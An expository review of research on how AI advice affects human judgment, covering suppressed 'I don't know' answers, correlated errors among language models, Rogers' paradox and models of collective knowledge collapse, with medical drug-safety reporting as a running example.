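All these experiments required a first answer from everyone. Outside the laboratory, a person with no useful signal can say "I don't know", so others know she has no information to add. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation.

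In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time without the AI and 6 percent of the time when they could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. The effect was just as strong when people saw the advice without asking for it (35 and 1 percent).

In the second experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Some of the unaided correct answers were surely lucky guesses, but a fall this large suggests that people also gave up things they had remembered correctly, so the AI was replacing private signals as well as filling gaps.

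Financial stakes reduced people's reliance on the AI a little. In some conditions, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with the AI declined only 2 percent of the time and were right 17 percent of the time, so they lost more than six cents a question on average. In the third, where they saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, they declined 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people without the AI. They also asked for advice less often when money was at stake.

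The fall in accuracy can't be generalized to AI as a whole, because the questions were chosen to trip up AI models. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered most of them correctly. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a public record, because readers can no longer tell which answers are based on any private evidence.

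### What an override reveals

When people go against an AI's advice, their disagreement is useful to others only if it is more common when the AI is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials. The advice was right in about two thirds of those cases (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points). The paper's accuracy comparisons imply that the advice was right in about three quarters of all trials, so an override was only weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Richer displays of the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

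It is hard to say how far these numbers apply to people who use current assistants at work. The experiments lasted a few hours at most, and many participants were students. The tasks gave them little evidence of their own, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient has much stronger evidence and may give advice less weight. Much of the advice came from old or deliberately poor models, or from a script. Someone who has seen a much better assistant be right for months might give its advice far more weight than a student who sees it for an hour. Logs from hospitals or offices could settle this if they recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, because an override rate alone doesn't show whether people who followed the advice deferred to it or already agreed with it.

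### Views that share a source

People also have to weigh the opinions of others who have consulted the same AI. Redundancy neglect is the failure to notice that several people's views share a source. In its extreme form, when people speak in turn, each treats every earlier statement as if it rested only on the speaker's private signal. The third person then counts the first person's signal twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times.

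In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) asked students how likely it was that a good was worth 100 rather than 0. Each student had a private signal that was correct with probability 0.7 and saw the probabilities that earlier participants had stated. Everyone from the second person onwards answered both before and after seeing their own signal, so the researchers could estimate the weight on each earlier signal separately.

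The results were evidence against redundancy neglect. Other people's early signals had no more influence than late ones, and participants underweighted all of them while weighting their own about correctly. In a separate treatment, where one person saw every signal directly, the weights were right. Angrisani and colleagues conclude that participants doubted others' ability to interpret their signals, and call this overconfidence. The low weights people gave their peers in the news and Osaka experiments fit this pattern.

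Redundancy neglect appears when several people act at once. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), each participant had a private number and tried to state the sum of her own and all earlier participants' numbers. When people moved one at a time, they only had to add their number to the previous entry, and 75 percent did so. In another version, four people moved in each round. All four entries in the second round then included the first round's numbers, so people in the third round had to add up those entries and subtract three times the first round's total, but most did not. Most of these games ended with entries at least ten times too extreme, and participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

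Neither experiment involved an AI, but four doctors who read the same AI answer before writing their opinions create the second kind of problem. Each opinion includes the AI's evidence, so a reader combining all four has to remove three copies of it. Readers who discount their colleagues' opinions anyway would accidentally remove some of this repeated evidence, but they would also lose some of what their colleagues had seen for themselves.

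Within one person, too little trust in an AI can similarly offset a failure to notice shared evidence. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a worker who fully trusts an AI but overlooks the overlap in their evidence can become less accurate as the AI gets stronger, once she holds more than half of the AI's cues. If she gives the AI only half the trust it deserves, this can happen only once she holds more than three quarters of them. Persuading people to trust a good AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still fail to notice how much of its evidence they already had.

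## Shared errors and the number of independent opinions

If four doctors each consult a different company's assistant, their opinions may not be four separate pieces of evidence, because the assistants learned from much the same text. If the assistants also tend to be wrong about the same things, a reader who treats the four opinions as independent is double counting.

### From agreement to an effective number

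Agreement between two assistants is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap, since accurate assistants often agree because both are right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Error correlation, written rho, removes this effect. To calculate it, a researcher marks each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the two advisers' marks across many questions. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. Suppose the two advisers above are wrong together on 5.5 percent of questions instead of 1 percent. Their error correlation is then 0.5, but their agreement rises only nine points, to 91 percent.

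The effective number of opinions is how many independent opinions would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. For N equally accurate advisers, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × rho).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N, but correlated errors only partly cancel, so the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1) × rho times as large. Ten advisers with rho = 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to about 1.47, because the effective number can never exceed 1/rho.

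The number of independent opinions describes the variance of an average, but it doesn't measure how often a majority vote will be right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives a limit on majority accuracy from a model in which each adviser's yes-or-no answer depends on a hidden score, and the scores are correlated. If each adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.6, even a majority vote of infinitely many advisers is wrong about 14 percent of the time. If the advisers were independent, the error rate would fall to zero.

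The value of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review, and found a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the hidden scores of openly available models from different families. (The correlation between the errors themselves is lower.) When they put the same question to one model repeatedly, the correlation was typically close to 1.

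### A market of copies

Many people who ask one assistant are in much the same position as many copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction market made up of such copies. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answers they believe, and the price of an answer serves as the group's estimate of its probability. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, traded on two-option questions about common misconceptions. Each copy saw the current price and bet only if its own confidence was higher.

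The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 40 copies were no more accurate.

Begin and colleagues also compared four families of models. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. All these models were small and dated from about 2023 to 2024. Questions about misconceptions also probably exaggerate shared errors, because the models have read the same misconceptions.

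Training models to produce the answers that people prefer seems to cause part of the similarity between copies. In one model family, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. But it may only make each model's answers more repeatable, without making different models more alike. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied a related training method to three different small models, the correlation across the group fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

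### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models. It covers more than 350, and those it discusses by name, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, date from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

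If that pattern continued, better assistants would make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remained. Hossain and colleagues' results for newer models are consistent with this. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from competing companies and have since been followed by newer versions. The three models correctly picked the better response in 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs of AI responses, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right only 66 percent of the time, but their error correlation was lower, at 0.20.

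If two assistants are each right on 92 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would be right on only about 40 percent of the questions that the first got wrong, compared with 92 percent if their errors were independent. By the effective-number formula, consulting a second assistant adds 0.28 of an independent opinion, a third adds 0.13, and the next seven together add 0.24. A million people who deferred to three such assistants, a third of them to each, would hold the equivalent of only 1.4 independent opinions.

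Two other studies found similar numbers using different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and 2025. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the random variation but not the model's underlying error. These underlying errors tended to be in the same direction across models.

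| Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 30 answers from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
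| 3 leading models of 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 leading and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

In the last row, combining leading and small models doubled the effective number of independent opinions, because the two groups shared few errors with each other. But a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models in the row above. Adding an independent opinion helps only if it is reasonably accurate.

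The most useful addition is therefore a model that is about as accurate as the others but makes different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more from them. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it from the best team worsened the team's performance more than removing any other member. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, because each could largely replace the other.

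### Adding people to the crowd

People may also make different mistakes from AI models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared people with 18 models on news headlines about age, gender and ethnic groups. Half the headlines were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups, for example by changing "men" to "women". The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now about two years old or older.

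Abels and Lenaerts used Yule's Q to measure the association between two advisers' errors. They multiplied the number of headlines both advisers got right by the number both got wrong, then multiplied the number only the first got right by the number only the second got right. Q is the first product minus the second, divided by their sum. It averaged 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 in mixed groups.

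These values have to be converted to correlations before they can go into the effective-number formula. If both members of a pair have their group's average accuracy, the values correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.2 between people and 0.55 between models. At those correlations, eight people would be worth about 3.3 independent people, and eight models about 1.6 independent models.

Mixing people with models improved the group's accuracy, but the size of the gain depended on how the researchers combined the answers. The next table gives the accuracy of groups of eight, using the models with the best scores on a standard test. The learned weights varied by subject, so if a person was good at judging headlines about age, their answers counted for more on those headlines.

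| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
| Models | 65% | 75% |
| People and models | 68% | 81% |

GPT-4o, the best single model, was right 72 percent of the time, more often than a simple average of people and models. The mixed group did better than GPT-4o only with weights learned from similar questions with known answers. Doctors who suspect a new side effect have no such questions for that drug, although their record on earlier suspicions might help.

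Kohli also found more independence among people than among models. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison favors people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and drew the human panels from the same 100. A mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

### What unanimity should look like

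Someone who consults several assistants sees only whether they agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers would visibly disagree, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the advisers visibly disagree on 61 percent of questions. Five such advisers would be unanimous on only 59 percent of questions.

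As a group of independent advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues show that which one becomes more likely depends on whether the advisers' accuracy is above or below 80 percent. At 70 percent accuracy, a split is more likely than a correct majority once there are 14 advisers. Disagreement is therefore normal in a group that works well, and a user who treated every split as a failure would discard good answers.

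Sasahara and colleagues call too little disagreement a "dissent deficit", and argue that it indicates shared errors if easy questions and differences in accuracy don't explain it. Their paper is purely theoretical, but Kohli's data show how often models can be wrong even when they all agree. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of the pairs they agreed on.

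### Are the questions simply hard?

Some of this correlation may have nothing to do with similarity between the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on what the researcher would have expected independent models to do. (Garg was also a co-author of the Kim study, one of those they re-examine.)

Suppose that half of a set of questions are easy and every adviser gets them right. On the other half, each adviser is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Across the whole set, the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, because they all fall on the hard questions. By the formula, any number of these advisers would amount to at most four effective opinions. This badly understates the value of pooling, because a majority of 101 advisers would be right about 98 percent of the time on the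 hard questions.

Jo and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each question its own difficulty and each model its own ability, then checking whether any correlation remained. On the questions where Kim and colleagues had found 60 percent agreement on wrong answers, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On a second set of questions, answered by a wider range of open models, some correlation remained and seemed to depend on the models' developers and families.

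The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated, but a correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. If all the models in a study fail on the same questions for the same reason, the method classes those questions as hard. Correcting for difficulty can therefore hide shared errors where they are most common. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

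Researchers can get round this problem by measuring difficulty with people or models outside the group being studied. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, and found that difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the nine models' accuracy on the main set of sentences and what independent models would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used the small open models to measure difficulty for the leading ones. Accounting for difficulty hardly changed the average correlation between leading models on one set of questions, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation in these two studies, though a question can be easy for people and still mislead every model.

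Another approach is to test whether pooling models' answers improves accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Even models with nothing in common could agree that often if one wrong option were tempting, but a lawyer who polled them would still get the wrong answer.

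The objection therefore applies more to explanations and general claims than to practical decisions. The correlation of 0.56 among the three models comes from one test, and it may be much lower on questions about drug safety or local conditions. A hospital that wants to know whether a second assistant would catch the first one's mistakes needs to test both on its own cases.

### Have the models' errors reached human forecasters?

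Shared errors matter most to a society if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events into a community prediction. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from 2019 to 2025. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

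That figure isn't comparable with those in the table of models above, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that did not. By this definition, two forecasters who always said "50 percent" would have identical errors, even if they had read nothing in common. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that surprised all the forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but does not calculate the correlation between individual forecasters on these questions.

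To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro compared each question's last community prediction before 1 November with its first one after 1 February 2023. The predictions had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But new information would move both people and models toward the truth, so Spiro then controlled for the direction of the actual outcome. After that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models' forecast and the earlier community prediction was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

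This result is weak evidence that no influence occurred. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The test also covered roughly the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, and measured influence using forecasts from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. The community prediction is a kind of median, so it would hardly move if a few forecasters copied an AI. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer, since their combined predictions were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25, the community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161.

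Spiro also compared the kinds of questions on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, their overconfidence across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87, and both people and models overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but that period included only 60 questions, and chance could easily have produced the change.

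If the earlier similarity is real, the models probably learned some of their biases from people. Forecasters could then share an AI's errors without consulting it, and a later rise in similarity would be hard to attribute to AI use. An experiment that gave a random subset of forecasters access to an assistant could separate the effect of AI use from biases that people and models already share.

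## Whether people still gather knowledge of their own

In the calculations above, every person has a private signal without having to gather it. In practice, a doctor gets one only by spending time with the patient, and an assistant's answer can make that time seem unnecessary. If she saw a patient lose his sight but wrote "no known link" because that was the assistant's answer, the evidence still exists in her memory and in the patient's chart. Researchers may find it later, as Rizzo's team did in Boston when they went through old records. If she never asked which drugs the patient takes, they will have nothing to find. A better reporting form can bring out only the evidence that doctors have already gathered.

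### Why cheap copying may leave nobody better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population in a changing world whose members can either find out for themselves what works or copy someone else, which takes less effort. He found that the population ends up no better off, on average, than if copying were impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox. When few people copy, they do well, because most of the people they might copy have up-to-date knowledge. This advantage leads more people to copy, and the knowledge in circulation goes out of date, until copying leaves people no better off than finding out for themselves.

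*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that learns from what people write. In its simulation, 4,000 people need to know 4,000 facts, the facts change at a rate of 5 percent per period, and finding out costs 0.3 if a right answer is worth 1. A simplified version with the same numbers shows how the balance arises. Suppose everyone writes down either what they found out or what the AI told them, and developers train the next AI on all of it. If a share f of people find out for themselves, the AI's accuracy settles at

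0.95f / (0.05 + 0.95f).

A person who finds the answer themselves gets 1 minus 0.3, or 0.70. If 30 percent of people do so, the AI is right 85 percent of the time, so asking it is worth 0.85 and more people ask. If only 5 percent do so, the AI is right 49 percent of the time and people go back to finding answers themselves. The two choices are equally good when about 12 percent find the answer themselves and the AI is right 70 percent of the time. Everyone then gets 0.70, the same as with no AI.

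People's shared knowledge is worse with the AI, though. Only 74 percent have the right answer, while without the AI everyone would have made the effort to find out and been right. The effort people save cancels out the accuracy they lose.

The paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding out. A person for whom finding out costs 0.5 would get 0.50 on her own and 0.70 from the AI, so she gains 0.20. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* shows that people with high costs gain, while those who go on finding out are no better or worse off than before. The same seems true of patients and doctors. A patient with no medical training gains a great deal from an assistant that doctors keep accurate, but the doctors get nothing extra for doing so. Text written by the AI itself makes it harder to keep the assistant accurate. If such text supplies half of the training data, the share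 of people who have to find out for themselves doubles, to about 25 percent in the example.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step. People who try to learn it for themselves succeed 62.7 percent of the time, after allowing for a penalty on learning this way. They can also ask an AI without penalty. After each step, the AI's chance of giving the right answer becomes equal to the share of people who currently have that answer.

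In the long run, 58 percent of people had the right behaviour, whether or not the AI was available. Making learning from the AI easier or more reliable than copying another person did not change this figure. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extended the simulation to several AIs and found nearly the same share, 57.8 percent. It also found that a good method for choosing whom to learn from raised the share well above that level.

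Collins and colleagues then tested whether people would do better by using a single AI more carefully. In one version, the AI was unavailable whenever its expected accuracy fell below that of learning for oneself. People relied on it much less, but the population's average stayed the same. In another version, people asked the AI first and learned for themselves if its answer failed. The average rose because they had a second chance to find the right answer. If the AI is right 58 percent of the time and a person's own attempt succeeds 62.7 percent of the time, she finds the right answer 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.373). She also adds new knowledge where the AI was wrong, and the AI later picks it up.

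This works only if people can tell that an answer has failed, as everyone in the simulation could. A programmer usually can, because the code doesn't run. A doctor who accepts "no known link" may never find out that the answer was wrong, because the eye disease has other possible causes and the patient may go to another hospital. Relearning therefore probably helps most with questions that get quick feedback, unlike those about drug safety.

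The simulations also partly show how often developers should update an AI. When people relearned after failures, updating beyond a certain frequency made hardly any difference, so developers could save the expense. Updating too rarely lowered the population's knowledge, especially when the world was changing fast. For example, an assistant's knowledge of new drugs would need updating far more often than its knowledge of anatomy.

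People may also lose the ability to find things out for themselves. Collins and colleagues modelled this by multiplying a person's chance of learning alone by 0.9 each time she used the AI, so ten uses reduce it from 63 percent to 22 percent. The population's average then dropped below the level it had reached with relearning alone. But when people could also copy one another, they gradually switched to copying, even though the model penalised it more than asking the AI, and the average stayed high.

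The 10 percent penalty is an assumption. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that handing mental work to AI can make it harder for people to learn skills and can weaken the skills they already have. The paper adds that the risk depends on how people use the AI, and that basic cognitive abilities may hold up better than particular skills.

### General knowledge as a by-product

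In Rogers' paradox, copying gets worse as fewer people find things out for themselves, so finding things out becomes worthwhile again. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, describes a case where a fall in learning instead weakens the incentive to learn, so learning falls further.

In the model, a doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of her patient. The model represents each as a number she has to estimate. Knowledge of the patient is worth nothing without general knowledge, though general knowledge may have some value alone. Her work on the patient also adds a little to what the whole profession knows, but she ignores this when deciding how hard to work, so AI advice that replaces some of her work also reduces what she adds to the profession's knowledge.

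General knowledge, by contrast, encourages people to gather knowledge of their own. When the profession understands a disease better, a doctor can do more with what she learns about a patient, so she has more reason to learn it.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community knows the general facts, and its reciprocal, 1/X, measures the remaining uncertainty. From one period to the next, the stock follows the rule

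1/X(next) = drift + 1/(X + new knowledge).

Each period, new knowledge raises the stock, and then the world changes a little, as when new diseases and treatments appear in medicine. This change adds a fixed amount of uncertainty, called the drift. Uncertainty is 1 divided by the stock. If the drift is 0.1, keeping the stock at 5 takes 5 new units each period. Those units raise the stock to 10 and lower the uncertainty to 0.1, and then the drift returns the uncertainty to 0.2 and the stock to 5.

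If the inflow halves to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 after one period and settles near 3.9. Even if the inflow drops by 90 percent, to 0.5, the stock settles at 2. A one-time fall in learning therefore does limited damage. Knowledge collapses only if the smaller stock discourages further learning so much that each period's inflow is too small to maintain the remaining stock.

### The tipping point

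Whether people still gather knowledge of their own depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly their effort responds to a change in the reward for learning. With an elasticity of 4, a 1 percent smaller reward reduces effort by about 4 percent.

Suppose a community is just able to maintain a small stock of knowledge, and the stock then shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The inflow needed to maintain it falls with the square of the stock, to one ten-thousandth, while the reward for effort falls with the square root, to one tenth. The stock recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. At an elasticity of 3, for example, effort falls to one thousandth, which is ten times what is needed to maintain the smaller stock. At 5, effort falls to one hundred-thousandth, which is a tenth of what is needed.

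Below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge ends up with the same long-run stock, and a more accurate AI only makes that stock smaller. Above 4, a community reaches a healthy stock only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise it loses all its general knowledge. As the AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the healthy stock falls until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the community loses all its general knowledge wherever it starts.

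The next table shows an example with an elasticity of 5, a drift of 0.1 and a community whose stock would be 5 without AI. The remaining numbers are illustrative. The left column gives the chance that a doctor judges her own patient correctly, and the right column the chance that she gets both the patient and the general facts right.

| Own patient right | Long-run stock | Tipping point | Both right |
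|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 5.0 | 0.003 | 66.5% |
| 71% | 4.1 | 0.008 | 67.5% |
| 73% | 3.2 | 0.02 | 67.3% |
| 75% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 65.1% |
| 76% | 1.5 | 0.16 | 58.9% |
| 77% | 0.9 | 0.33 | 51.0% |
| 78% | 0 | none | 0% |

At first the better advice more than makes up for the lost general knowledge. Later improvements in the advice are worth less, because the doctor already knows most of what she needs about the patient, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises and then falls in this way under fairly mild conditions. They also prove it for elasticities below 4, although welfare then reaches zero only in the limit of a perfectly accurate AI. (This result is their case for deliberately limiting the accuracy of AI advice.)

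The collapse in the last row would take a very long time. If people added no new knowledge, uncertainty would grow by 0.1 each period. The stock would drop from 5 to 2.5 after two periods and to 1 after eight, but it would take more than 3,000 periods to reach 0.003, the point from which it could no longer recover even if people gave up the AI. The early decline is therefore a more realistic worry than total collapse, and it occurs at any elasticity.

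Better pooling helps at every level of AI accuracy. If twice as many people shared what they learned in the example, the stock in the last row would be 2.0 instead of zero, and doctors would get both parts right 66 percent of the time. Each doctor's effort adds as much to general knowledge as before, but twice as many contributions reach everyone, and the larger stock makes effort more worthwhile. But the accuracy at which knowledge collapses rises only with the logarithm of the community's size, so doubling the community raises it from 77 to just 80 percent. A profession could not rely on better pooling alone if AI advice kept improving.

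### Is effort that elastic?

Nobody knows whether the elasticity of effort is above 4 in any profession. Kallel and El Louadi say the model depends heavily on this unmeasured value, which they expect to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and professional reputation, whereas people whose effort nobody monitors may stop as soon as an AI meets their needs. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the modellers' own research centre, the Stone Center, similarly says that AI would erode collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it.

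Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, tracking how much each active person contributes to public knowledge and how many people stop contributing. But they define the elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 refers to the response of effort to its reward. A 10 percent improvement in an AI might reduce the reward for learning by 2 percent or by 50 percent, and a researcher would need to know the size of that reduction to compare the measured figure with 4. They acknowledge a related problem, that such a study would not recover the model's own parameter without further information.

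The threshold of 4 also depends on how closely public contributions follow private effort. In the basic model, halving effort halves the contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if halving effort reduced the contribution by only 29 percent, collapse would require an elasticity above 8. Contributions might fall this little in hospitals that require a written report on every unusual case, however much thought the doctor gave it.

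There is little direct evidence that people are learning less. Activity on public question-and-answer sites has declined, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. They also say that the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically redirected the effort they save to work that adds to public knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi are also wary because people predicted that writing, printing and the internet would cause mental decline, and each time institutions and individuals adapted. They don't regard this as decisive, because earlier tools mostly stored and spread what people had worked out, whereas an AI can do the working out.

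### Who else adds to the stock?

In the basic model, an AI's advice about a patient becomes less useful as the profession's knowledge declines, but it stays equally accurate. Kallel and El Louadi instead describe the advice itself as getting worse as general knowledge declines, and they treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. If this is what happens in practice, total collapse is less likely, because worse advice would give doctors a reason to learn again, much as in Rogers' paradox. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models this kind of feedback, with AI first displacing people and the displacement partly reversing as the data deteriorate. But people would have to notice the deterioration, and the experiments on wrong advice about film details suggest that they may not.

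Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical people who each make one choice and are then replaced. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to produce and pass on general knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution supported the young long after having children of their own. An AI that gives good advice about individual cases doesn't reduce their effort, because they were never working to get such advice.

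The objection changes the numbers a lot. Suppose experienced doctors add 0.1 units of knowledge every period regardless of AI, a fiftieth of what the community needed to maintain its original stock. In the last row of the table, the long-run stock would then be 1.5 instead of zero, and doctors would get both parts right 61 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent without AI. A small group of dedicated people would therefore turn a collapse into a moderate loss. Robbins suggests creating senior posts in medicine, law and other fields for checking and correcting AI output.

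But these experts learned as beginners by working through ordinary cases, which AI advice discourages. If beginners stop doing this work, there will eventually be no experienced people left. The 0.1 units therefore depend on continuing to train new experts.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, a contribution they say the model sets to zero. This is true of the basic version, but in an extension Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge each period, which enters the formula in the same way as the contribution from Robbins's experts. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. More AI-generated knowledge raises it, while more accurate personal advice still lowers it. Progress in AI is likely to bring both, so the extension doesn't determine whether the stock rises or falls overall.

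AI could also make people's efforts go further, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that gets better at pooling people's knowledge as its advice improves. With an elasticity of 5, the pooling would have to improve about twelvefold for every unit of precision added to the advice, or general knowledge would still eventually vanish. (In the table, the AI in the last row adds half a unit.)

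### Theorems and side effects

AI systems have already added to general knowledge in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 project in which an AI searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). For some matrix sizes, it found methods that need fewer multiplications than the best known before. They also cite AI systems that prove theorems with the help of proof assistants, programs that check proofs mechanically.

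Such results are strong evidence against the idea that AI only recycles what people already know. They also fit the extended model. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI can create real novelty in such areas because a program can check objectively whether each attempt is correct. Mathematics also has the advantage that theorems don't go out of date. Its drift is zero, so the stock of knowledge never shrinks, even if nobody adds to it.

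Drug side effects differ from theorems in both respects. New drugs reach patients every year, so what doctors know about the drugs in use goes out of date. No program can check a suspected side effect mechanically, because the evidence has to come from patients. An AI that can prove deep theorems could probably suggest a biological mechanism, design a better study or find a pattern in existing records that people had missed. It would learn more from each observation, so a profession might need fewer observations, but the profession would still need some.

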